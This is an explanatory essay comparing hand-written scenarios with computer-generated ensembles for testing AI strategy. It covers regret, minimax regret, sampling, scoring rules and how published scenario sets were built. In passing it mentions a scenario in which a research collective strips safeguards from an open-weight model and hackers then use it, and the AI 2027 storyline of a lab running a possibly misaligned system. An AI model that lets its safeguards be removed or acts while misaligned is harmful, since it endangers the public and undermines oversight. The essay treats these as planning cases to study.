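# Computer-generated scenario ensembles and hand-picked scenarios for AI strategy

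## Why the choice of futures matters for AI strategy

Scenario planning and robust decision making (RDM) are two ways to test a plan when nobody can reliably predict the conditions it will face. In scenario planning, people write a few contrasting accounts of the future and ask how the plan would fare in each. In RDM, analysts run a computer model over hundreds or thousands of futures, then use an algorithm to describe the ones in which the plan fails. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed RDM from the early 1990s. Governments, AI developers and research funders can use either method to test their AI strategies, since they must act now but disagree about how the technology will develop. The methods produce their futures differently, which matters because a plan that looks wise against one set of futures can look foolish against another.

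### Deep uncertainty about AI

Much of the argument over AI strategy depends on the AI timeline and alignment difficulty. The AI timeline is the time until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Alignment difficulty is the amount of work needed to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

Estimates of the timeline vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, collects the main ones as of early 2026. Language models drafted the review, and human researchers directed and checked it. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey from the year before. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation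 of labour. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, within one to four years.

Differing definitions explain only part of this spread, since Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Track records cannot yet show whose timeline is right, because artificial general intelligence has not arrived. An analysis of 95 past predictions, cited in the review, found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed.

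Alignment difficulty has no obvious unit of measurement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes alignment as a hard technical problem and says that researchers have an extremely limited understanding of what goals AI systems develop during training. It expects systems capable of catastrophic harm in the coming years or decades, a wide range for anyone budgeting for alignment work.

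Decision analysts call this condition deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a situation in which decision-makers do not know, or disagree about, how likely various events are or which model best links their actions to the consequences. Many analysts extend the term to disagreement about how good or bad the outcomes would be. An insurer pricing car insurance does not face deep uncertainty, because past claims supply probabilities that everyone accepts, and the insurer can multiply each loss by its probability and add the results. Two officials who disagree about AI timelines can do the same calculation, but each official's answer will depend on the probabilities he or she assumed.

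According to Lempert and colleagues, planning from a single agreed prediction tends to lead to either gridlock, in which people argue over the projections and never reach the solutions, or overconfidence, in which they adopt a plan that fails once the future departs from the forecast. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) identifies both dangers in AI governance and proposes robust decision making (RDM) as an alternative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including short ones, and concludes that developers need safety measures they can apply at any time. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much a planner should invest in preparations that a long timeline might make unnecessary.

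### Strategies, futures and regret

A strategy is a course of action adopted before the uncertainties resolve. A future is one complete assignment of values to the uncertain quantities, such as how many years it takes for AI to automate AI research and how much work alignment takes. A scenario is a described future or group of futures, which people may write themselves or find by computation. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), in which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out RDM at length, instead reserves "scenario" for a future together with the strategy that plays out in it.

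A single assumed value can decide a policy question. In 2007 the United States Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know if the programme would cost taxpayers money or save it. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that after a large attack Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance, which made the programme look expensive. RAND analysts ran a model thousands of times, varying the compensation from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses along with 16 other quantities. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the two agencies' answer. RAND is describing its own success here, so its claims about influencing the debate deserve some caution, but the point about the assumption does not depend on those claims.

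To compare strategies across futures, an analyst needs a measure. Raw performance is an awkward one, because some futures are so harsh that every strategy does badly in them, and a poor result there says little about the choice. Regret corrects for this. It measures how much worse a strategy does in a future than the best available strategy would have done in that same future:

regret of strategy *j* in future *f* = (best performance of any available strategy in *f*) − (performance of *j* in *f*)

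The definition of regret follows the statistician L. J. Savage. RAND's version adds an index for the values used to judge performance, since two people who weigh outcomes differently will compute different regrets from the same events. The book also gives a relative form, which divides regret by the best attainable performance, because a shortfall of $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. When outcomes are costs, regret is the strategy's cost minus the lowest cost available in that future.

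Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a strategy by this measure. The planner finds each strategy's largest regret over all the futures on the list, then takes the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive under deep uncertainty. It is also called least worst regret. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) describes it as much used in practice, including in decisions about how much conventional generating capacity Great Britain should secure several years ahead.

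### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer must choose between two safety strategies and only two quantities are uncertain. *T* is the number of years until AI automates AI research. *D* is the number of years of safety work that alignment needs at the ordinary pace. All the numbers and rules in this example are invented.

The steady strategy keeps the ordinary pace at no extra cost. It fails if *D* is greater than *T*, because the deadline arrives before the work is done. The intensive strategy doubles the pace, so *T* calendar years yield 2*T* years of work, and it fails only if *D* is greater than 2*T*. It costs 1 unit a year for all *T* years, even if the work finishes early. Failure costs 30 units under either strategy.

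The intensive strategy is therefore worth its cost only in a fairly narrow range of futures. If *D* is no greater than *T*, both strategies succeed, and if *D* is greater than 2*T*, both fail, so the extra spending makes no difference in either case. The intensive strategy succeeds where the steady one fails only when *D* is greater than *T* but no greater than 2*T*. Even then, it is the cheaper choice only while *T* is under 30, because above that it costs more than the failure it prevents.

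Suppose the developer's planning team writes two scenarios, one with a short timeline (*T* = 5) and one with a long timeline (*T* = 20). The team agrees that alignment needs eight years of ordinary work, so *D* is 8 in both. Later a colleague proposes a third scenario, in which *T* is 35.

| Future | Cost, steady | Cost, intensive | Regret, steady | Regret, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5, *D* = 8 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
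| *T* = 20, *D* = 8 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Largest regret, two futures** | | | **25** | **20** |
| *T* = 35, *D* = 8 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| **Largest regret, three futures** | | | **25** | **35** |

With two futures, minimax regret selects the intensive strategy, because its maximum regret is 20 and the steady strategy's is 25. Adding a third future raises the intensive strategy's maximum regret to 35 and leaves the steady strategy's at 25, so the rule selects the steady strategy instead. The team changed the result by adding a future to its list, without learning anything new about AI.

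The recommendation also reverses when the team averages regret across equally weighted futures, so the reversal does not depend on using a rule that considers only extremes. Over two futures, the average regrets are 12.5 for steady and 10 for intensive, which favors intensive. Over three, they are about 8.3 and 18.3, which favors steady. Under minimax regret, the exact length of the long timeline matters less than whether it exceeds 25 years. With the short future fixed at *T* = 5, the intensive strategy is ahead for any long timeline from 8 years to just under 25, and the steady strategy is ahead for any over 25.

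The result is just as sensitive to the choice of short-timeline future. If that future is three years long instead of five, eight years of work no longer fit even at double pace. Both strategies then fail there, so the steady strategy's regret drops to 0, and it also wins when the long future is the original 20 years. A team that became more alarmed about short timelines could therefore end up choosing to spend less under the same method.

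Counted from 2026, 35 years means 2061, which is close to the median in the earlier of the two surveys of AI researchers. That survey asked about a more demanding milestone than the automation of AI research, so the comparison is loose. Some planners would drop the 35-year scenario because of recent progress and others would insist on keeping it, so the choice of strategy would depend on who drew up the list.

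Each year the operator of the British electricity system recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter, and its 2015 report used minimax regret over 19 scenarios. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reworked the calculation and found that two extreme scenarios alone produced the same recommendation as all 19, 47.8 gigawatts. The paper adds that the recommendation for that year held up under further analyses, but whoever set the two extreme scenarios had in effect determined it.

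RAND's book lists related faults, which it traces to Savage himself. The rule can be too sensitive to improbable futures with very large consequences. When a group uses it, a view has the same importance however many people hold it, and participants can manipulate the outcome by misreporting how much weight they give to different futures. In the example, a manager could avoid the cost of intensive safety work by getting one sufficiently long timeline onto the list.

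### Exploratory modelling and the origins of RDM

RDM grew out of dissatisfaction with prediction. Lempert and Popper recall that in the early 1990s they were working separately at RAND on problems of deep uncertainty, notably climate change and eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. Bankes, a computer scientist there, was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy, particularly preparation for the next wars rather than the previous ones.

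In a note for the United States Army, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) advocated exploratory modelling. He distinguished models that can be validated by experiment, and can therefore predict, from models that cannot be validated. He argued that most models of interest to policymakers are of the second kind, and that problems arise when people treat their output as predictions. He illustrated this with a fictional combat simulation in which the military's best experts include every detail that might matter. The simulation grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of input values, so its operators can run only a few cases. The project eventually becomes too unwieldy to continue, and work on a successor begins immediately.

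Bankes proposed using simpler models and running them many times. He treated each run as "a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself". A single run doesn't support a policy conclusion, but an analyst can look across many runs for a pattern that supports an argument, for instance that one option avoids the worst cases under every plausible set of assumptions. His *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) appeared in *Operations Research* the following year.

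The 2003 book turned this into a method for choosing strategies. Analysts assemble an ensemble, a large and deliberately varied collection of futures, and look for a strategy with small regret across a wide range of them and under many different values. They use a computer to search for futures in which a promising strategy fails, revise the strategy, and try again. The book favours adaptive strategies, which change course as information arrives. A developer might, for example, start at the intensive pace and slow down if timelines lengthen. Small regret over a wide range is a looser standard than minimax regret, and the interactive search for weaknesses was meant to address the faults listed earlier. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions.

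In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes describes an early commercial use of scenario ensembles. A car manufacturer had to choose among six product programmes, with about a billion dollars at stake, and a forecast on standard assumptions favoured Program 2. Bankes reports that the forecast persuaded nobody who held a different view of the market, since anyone could think of a plausible future in which another programme won. His team mapped the regret of all six programmes over a range of production costs and sales volumes, and found that none was best everywhere. Staff from engineering, marketing and finance, who had been talking past one another, could now point to the region of the map that worried them.

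Computer-generated scenario ensembles have seen little use in AI strategy so far. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests an open model that would generate tens of thousands of futures so that policy institutes could test their plans against them. Its author knew of nobody doing such work for AI governance, but that is one person's impression, not a survey of the field. The proposal assumes that AI governance is too complex for ordinary scenario planning, which the author says is worth testing.

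The three-future table illustrates the case for computed futures. Lempert and colleagues write that when traditional methods use a few scenarios to stand for many futures, the choice of scenarios can appear arbitrary or biased. RAND's 2003 book argues that a sufficiently diverse ensemble will most likely contain a useful approximation of the future that arrives, so an argument true of every member will be true of that future too. This reasoning depends on the ensemble being diverse enough, but the book concedes that there were then no widely accepted standards for judging the software that generates such futures. It advises analysts to err on the side of including implausible ones. That advice is a problem under minimax regret, because a single future can change the choice, as the 35-year timeline did.

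A computer could replace the planning team's three futures with ten thousand combinations of *T* and *D*, but someone would still have to decide whether *T* can run to 20 years or to 35. Does generating the futures by computer stop the recommendation from depending on one person's choices, or does it just depend on whoever sets the limits instead?

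## How hand-picked AI futures are made

People who write scenarios by hand also limit which futures are considered, by choosing which possibilities to write up and which to drop. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recorded its choices in detail when it built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff wanted scenarios that policymakers could use. They described their procedure as a practical mixture of methods and did not claim that it would suit other studies.

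### Choosing the parameters

The staff began with 25 parameters that they thought could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to seek an international agreement. They cut the list to nine by favouring parameters as causally independent of one another as possible. They dropped public backlash because it would matter mainly through its effect on other things, such as the chance of a safety agreement, and job losses because these would largely follow from how autonomous AI systems become. They also dropped a sudden take-off, in which AI goes from automating half of AI research to superintelligence in under a month, because they thought it mostly raises the chance of misalignment. A planner worried about timelines might well have kept it, because it affects how much warning anyone gets.

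Each of the nine remaining parameters became a yes-or-no question. The list includes open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download.

| Core parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole research and development process at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
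| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
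| Powerful open-weight models | The public can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on developing the most powerful models |

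Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. This coding is easy to handle, but it leaves out dates. The AI developer choosing between a steady and an intensive safety strategy needed to know whether the long timeline exceeded 25 years, and a "no" on automated research isn't enough to determine that. The staff added dates when they wrote each scenario year by year, but the slowest scenario ends in 2029, so a 20-year timeline and a 35-year one would look the same in it.

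### Discarding combinations

The staff used morphological analysis to reduce the 512 combinations. This method lists the possible values of each parameter, forms every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. The staff checked pairs and triplets of values instead of whole futures, which saves a great deal of effort because one impossible pair rules out every future that contains it. Nine yes-or-no parameters have 144 pairs of values to check. Each rejected pair rules out 128 futures, a quarter of the total, and each rejected triplet rules out 64.

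Analysts who reject only contradictory combinations are applying a test of logic. The Centre's staff went further and discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They gave four examples and acknowledged that people differ about what is plausible or relevant.

The example closest to a contradiction combines a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral agreement. An American developer that is a year ahead of everyone must also be a year ahead of China, which contradicts the narrow lead. But the front-runner could be Chinese, which is consistent with an American lead of less than a year, and the rule removes that future too.

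The staff also removed scenarios with an arms race but no automated AI research, because they thought governments would probably not make AI a national security priority until automated research was producing very rapid gains. This is a forecast of how governments behave, and other analysts have taken an early state-led race seriously. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that opens with intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months.

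The other two examples concern relevance. The staff considered unsolved alignment less critical where nobody has automated AI research, so they discarded that pairing. This could be a serious loss for a developer planning its safety spending. Under the invented rules used earlier, if the timeline is 20 years and alignment takes 30 years of work, the intensive strategy is the better choice because it costs 20 units, while the steady strategy costs 30 and fails. A planner who tests strategies only where timelines are short, or where alignment is solved, will miss this case.

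The staff thought it plausible that powerful open-weight models could match closed ones, but they wrote only about futures in which people misuse such models. They dropped the combination of freely available powerful models and little misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but to focus on the cases that mattered more to policy and to keep the set manageable. If an official uses the set to test a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models, the ban will tend to look good, because the set leaves out the futures in which a ban would give up benefits for little gain in safety. One published ending softens this a little by having companies release older or smaller models that serve many people well, but no ending shows the release of a frontier model turning out to be harmless.

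The Centre's printed notation for this exclusion rules out powerful open-weight models combined with failed guardrails, which seems to be the case the staff meant to keep. Anyone repeating the procedure would have to guess which version of the rule the staff applied. Either version removes a quarter of the combinations, and the four rules together, taken literally, leave 210 of the 512.

### From combinations to stories

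Logical rules could not narrow the couple of hundred remaining combinations to a readable set, so the staff looked for situations they considered essential. One was competition between the United States and China that might turn into conflict, with automated AI research, a marginal American lead and no treaty. They then asked whether changing the other parameters would alter the story enough to matter for a decision, and if not, they merged the variation into another scenario. The staff wrote that they had no fixed number of scenarios in mind but wanted no more than ten, to avoid overwhelming readers.

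*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings, which is presumably why the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* refers to ten visions. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control the most advanced systems.

Feedback from outside experts changed some of the scenarios. The Centre consulted 20 people from academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Some of the experts suggested that it might instead lead to a long standoff between cautious rivals, so the final version has one ending of each kind. The staff considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

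They wrote the stories first and then added numbers, whereas analysts who build an ensemble start from the numbers. For instance, they assumed that the computing power behind the largest training run would at first grow 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, then grow more slowly.

### Three sets chosen on other grounds

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has one main storyline. Their summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents it as their best guess about the effects of superhuman AI, informed by trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI system to make its research 50 times faster. OpenBrain does not know whether the system is aligned, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

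AI 2027's authors chose the drivers themselves and supported them with separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals and the speed of progress, including a quantitative model of timelines. Co-author Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that these supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. The format still leaves out every other path. The authors' organisation, AI Futures Project, acknowledges this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) and adds that readers of a scenario cannot tell which parts its authors are sure of.

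In RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) present eight futures. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. The futures form a grid. Its two rows separate AGI development by one leading actor from development by several. Its four columns give the geopolitical result: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The grid has no axis for timelines or alignment difficulty. Pavel, Ke and colleagues chose the outcomes with the greatest impact rather than the most probable ones, and assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They also considered a fifth result, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on everyone else, but folded it into the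 first two columns.

The grid is awkward for testing a strategy because it fixes the geopolitical result in advance. An American official would want to know whether a policy makes a good result more likely, and can't learn that from a scenario that already contains the result. In RDM, the model would calculate the result from the conditions and the strategy. Pavel and colleagues wanted to stimulate thinking and made no policy recommendations, so this is more a limit on how others can use their work than a fault in it.

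The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves out any action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against each future. The office first built such a set in 2023, with more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then used morphological analysis and a related mapping exercise to narrow these to 13 coherent futures, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

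For the 2026 update, the office separated job displacement from AI adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each from one to five. That allows 15,625 combinations, and the set again contains five of them. Officials added one new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. They did not estimate how likely any scenario was. They generally assumed that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though they accept that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption. A department planning for that combination would have to write its own scenario.

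The four teams selected futures for their probability, their impact, their usefulness to policymakers or their diversity. None of these criteria yields a representative sample. A strategy could do well in all four sets of scenarios and still fail in an ordinary future that no team included.

The teams were also connected. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both helped write *AI 2027*, were among the Centre's 20 experts. So was Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their report. The Centre also usually used the computing power projections in *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own. Agreement between these sets of scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

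### What writing a plan out can expose

The best argument for writing scenarios by hand is what the writer learns by doing it. The AI Futures Project argues that "many policy proposals for navigating AGI fall apart under scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, with every actor already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing.

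The group's best example is a scenario it was drafting, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that codes better than any human. The writers noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop this technology to an earlier part of the story, and they changed their current policy priorities as a result.

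A computer would not have found that gap on its own. An analyst could build a model that varies the year in which a pause begins, and the pause would work in every one of thousands of runs unless someone had thought to make its success depend on verification.

Scenario scrutiny can also show that a proposal misses the main problem. The group considers laws that make AI developers liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must either continue with a system that may be misaligned or shut it down and lose its lead to China, and it is hard to see how liability would help at that point. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reply that this is the wrong scenario. The group welcomes that reply because the two sides would then be debating which future is plausible rather than general principles.

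The test's proponents accept that a plausible success story is only a minimum requirement. The question about equilibrium is also less reliable than it sounds. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that political leaders often act from ego or whim, and that writers should not assume rational behaviour from states that have not shown it. The essay allows for such cases in a footnote, provided writers explain why an actor ignores its own interests.

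Hand-written scenarios can also include sudden breaks and deliberate reactions that no publicly known model of AI strategy contains. In one ending of The Plateau, a research collective strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, hackers use it, and governments ban the publication of large models. Each step is a response to the one before, and a modeller extrapolating from trends would have no reason to produce the sequence.

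In role-play, several people supply the reactions. RAND ran six sessions of the exercise that Predd and colleagues describe. After the news of the Chinese programme, participants learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering Chinese progress or speeding up American work. Those who put safety first were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. A modeller could turn these reactions into rules, but a single rule for "the American response" would leave out this disagreement.

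### The charge of anchoring

Detail makes a written scenario useful to its author but may mislead its readers. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that policymakers can anchor on a scenario, letting their first impression of a risk shape every later estimate. They think this is more likely when planners have a single scenario, but add that decision-makers given several often fix on one anyway.

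Vivid detail makes the problem worse because of what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a longer story more likely because its parts fit together, even though adding an event can never make the whole story more probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of coming true.

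Montgomery and Nelson cite an example from the researcher Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90 percent of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely event. Preparing for a surprise attack meant keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert, which increased the risk of accidental war. More scenarios would not have helped much if nine in ten still made the same assumption, and the same would be true of computer-generated scenarios.

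The charge is plausible, but Montgomery and Nelson support it with general research on judgment and with historical cases. Only experiments on people who read scenarios can show how strong the effect is. Montgomery and Nelson still want planners to use scenarios. They consider thinking deliberately about fictional futures better than letting familiar ones shape judgment unnoticed, and they recommend a diverse set that includes commonplace futures.

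Some of their other advice, to change as little about the future as possible and to avoid heroic assumptions about technology, looks riskier now. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a success rate of about 50% grew from roughly four minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. A cautious writer in 2020 would probably have ruled out such rapid growth. Avoiding heroic assumptions helps keep scenarios realistic, but it also favours slow timelines.

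The AI Futures Project describes anchoring as perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and notes that authors may overrate a future simply because they have imagined it in detail. Its answer is to recommend policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and turning points. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he and his co-authors hoped to inspire lots of other people to write their own.

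This reply is sensible, but it implies that a few good stories are not enough. Anyone who claims that a policy works in many plausible worlds has to examine many of them, and written scenarios are slow to produce. The Centre for Future Generations, with help from 20 outside experts, took eight months to turn 512 combinations into ten endings.

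## How an ensemble of futures is built and scored

A computer can evaluate 512 combinations in well under a second, but people first have to decide which quantities to vary (X), which strategies to compare (L), how those quantities and strategies produce results (R), and which results matter (M). RDM analysts call this scheme XLRM, and it comes from RAND's 2003 book. The four parts are short for the AI developer choosing between steady and intensive safety work.

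| Part | Contents | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| X, exogenous uncertainties | Conditions the planner doesn't control | *T*, years until AI automates AI research; *D*, years of ordinary work that alignment needs |
| L, policy levers | Actions the planner can take | Steady pace or intensive pace |
| R, relationships | The model that turns conditions and actions into results | Steady fails if *D* > *T*; intensive fails if *D* > 2*T* |
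| M, measures | The results by which the planner judges | Whether alignment is finished in time; total cost |

The rest of the method is the loop of testing and revision from RAND's book. Lempert and colleagues put two steps between the test and the revision. Analysts look for what the failures have in common, often with an algorithm such as the patient rule induction method (PRIM), and the people responsible for the decision weigh each strategy's trade-offs.

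Each uncertainty also needs a range, the lowest and highest values that the sampling allows. Here both *T* and *D* run from 0 to 20 years. In an early RAND study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, analysts took ranges from published economic estimates and required the model to reproduce fifty years of growth and energy use. A model of AI development has no comparable record to match, so its ranges depend more on judgment, and changing them can change the scores.

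### Sampling the ranges

A full grid, which runs every combination of values, is practical for two uncertain quantities. Ten values of *T* and ten of *D* make 100 futures. But RAND's terrorism insurance model had 17 uncertain quantities, and ten values of each would make 10¹⁷ futures, far too many to run.

Latin hypercube sampling covers each range with far fewer runs. The analyst first chooses the number of futures, then cuts every range into that many equal bands. The computer draws one value from each band and pairs the values at random, so that each band of each parameter appears exactly once. With four futures, the bands are five years wide, and one possible sample looks like this:

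| | *T* 0–5 | *T* 5–10 | *T* 10–15 | *T* 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***D* 15–20** | | | *T* = 12, *D* = 18 | |
| ***D* 10–15** | *T* = 2, *D* = 12 | | | |
| ***D* 5–10** | | | | *T* = 19, *D* = 7 |
| ***D* 0–5** | | *T* = 8, *D* = 3 | | |

Every row and every column holds one future. A full grid with four values of each parameter would need 16 runs instead of four to cover the same bands, and the difference grows quickly with the number of parameters. A thousand Latin hypercube futures give a thousand different values of each parameter, whether the model has two parameters or 17.

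The guarantee applies to each parameter separately, not to combinations of them. A sample along the diagonal, pairing the shortest timeline with the easiest alignment and so on up to the longest and hardest, would still have one future in every row and column. But it would contain no future with a short timeline and hard alignment, the case a safety team most needs to examine. Random pairing makes such a pattern very unlikely in a large sample, and some software also searches for well-spread pairings.

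A developer can space values evenly without believing that they are equally likely. It may run as many futures with a two-year timeline as with a 19-year one to learn how each strategy performs in both, even if it believes that one timeline is ten times as likely as the other.

### Exploring and forecasting with the same runs

A Monte Carlo forecast also runs a model thousands of times on randomly drawn inputs. The analyst first gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, which describes how likely each value is, and the computer draws futures in those proportions. If a strategy fails in half the runs, the analyst reports a 50 percent chance of failure. In an exploratory ensemble, 50 percent is only the share of tested futures in which the strategy failed.

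The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large federal dams on the Colorado River, chose the exploratory reading when it compared new operating rules for the river's two main reservoirs. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why. DMDU stands for "decision making under deep uncertainty", the family of methods that includes RDM. A risk percentage depends heavily on the set of river flows used to calculate it, and each set rests on an assumption, for instance that future flows will resemble those of the past 30 years. Hydrologists don't agree on which assumption is right. Planners may overlook serious dangers if the river turns out drier than the set they used, or impose needless costs if it turns out wetter.

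The agency instead built a broad set of flows, including conditions outside the observed record, and designed it to leave few gaps. It uses the resulting percentages to rank the alternatives and does not present them as chances of success. An analyst estimating those chances would do the same arithmetic, dividing the number of runs that meet the goal by the total, but would be making a different claim. A reader who sees "fails in 50 percent of futures" can easily mistake it for a forecast.

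### Three scores for two strategies

Once every strategy has a result in every future, somebody has to condense thousands of results into a comparison. Three common scores are the share of futures in which a strategy fails, its largest regret and its average cost. With *T* and *D* each sampled evenly from 0 to 20, a very large ensemble gives these values:

| Score | Steady | Intensive | Better strategy |
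|---|---|---|---|
| Share of futures failed | 50% | 25% | Intensive |
| Largest regret | just under 30 | 20 | Intensive |
| Average cost | 15 | 17.5 | Steady |

The shares follow from the shape of the ensemble, which is a square 20 years on each side. The steady strategy fails wherever *D* is greater than *T*, which is half the square. The intensive strategy fails only where *D* is greater than 2*T*, a triangle 10 years wide and 20 years high that covers a quarter of the square.

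The steady strategy has its largest regret when timelines are very short. If *T* is half a year and *D* is slightly more, steady work just misses the deadline and results in a loss of 30 units, while intensive work would have succeeded with a loss of 0.5, so the regret is 29.5. The intensive strategy does worst when *T* is 20, as in the planning team's long-timeline scenario.

The steady strategy costs 30 units in half the futures and nothing in the rest, so its average cost is 15 units. The intensive strategy has a cost for *T* years in every future, which averages 10 units, and a further cost of 30 units in a quarter of the futures, which adds 7.5 and brings its average to 17.5.

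Using the same model, ranges and runs, a developer that adopts either of the first two scores will choose intensive work, and one that adopts the third will choose steady work. The choice of score therefore largely determines the strategy, and further computing cannot show which score is right.

The share of futures failed ignores spending, so the intensive strategy would still win on it if it cost a thousand units a year. Largest regret depends on a few extreme futures, as it did in the British capacity recommendation, so it needs a large sample. In the four futures of the small grid, the largest regret is 18 for the steady strategy and 19 for the intensive one, so minimax regret picks the steady strategy. But about one future in eight gives the steady strategy a regret above 20, and the grid includes none of these. The grid does give the correct shares of futures failed, 50 percent for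 the steady strategy and 25 percent for the intensive one.

Average cost depends on the number of units assigned to failure. If that number were above 40 instead of 30, the intensive strategy would have the lower average cost and would do better on all three scores. Anyone who regards misaligned AI as a possible catastrophe will think 30 units is too low, but will also find it hard to defend any particular higher figure.

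Averaging over evenly spread futures also brings probability back in, because it gives each future the same weight, as if all were equally likely. The failure ranking is safer in this example because intensive work never fails in a future where steady work succeeds. Its failure rate therefore can't be higher than steady work's, whatever probabilities we assign to the futures. That wouldn't be guaranteed if each strategy failed in some futures where the other succeeded.

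Analysts who want to use regret but not rely on its extreme values often score a strategy by the share of futures in which its regret stays within a limit. They have to choose the limit, and that choice can change which strategy ranks higher. With a limit of 10 units, the steady strategy stays within it in 75 percent of futures and the intensive one in 62.5 percent. With a limit of 18, the shares are 83 and 90.5 percent. The two strategies tie at a limit of 15.

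For its new operating rules, the Bureau of Reclamation scored each alternative by the percentage of futures in which it met a stated goal. The agency acknowledges that other scores exist, but chose this one because experts could set a suitable goal for each resource, such as water deliveries or fish, and because a clear pass or fail makes it easier to study what conditions lead to failure. One goal is to keep Lake Powell's surface above 3,500 feet in every month from 2027 to 2060. A future with one low month counts the same as a future with decades of them, so a planner who cares how long the lake stays low would need a different goal.

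### Comparing trade-offs and revising the strategies

RDM's developers continue the analysis after scoring. Lempert and colleagues describe the method as a conventional risk analysis run backward. Analysts usually agree on probabilities and then calculate the best choice. In RDM, they start with the choice and work out what someone would have to believe to prefer it.

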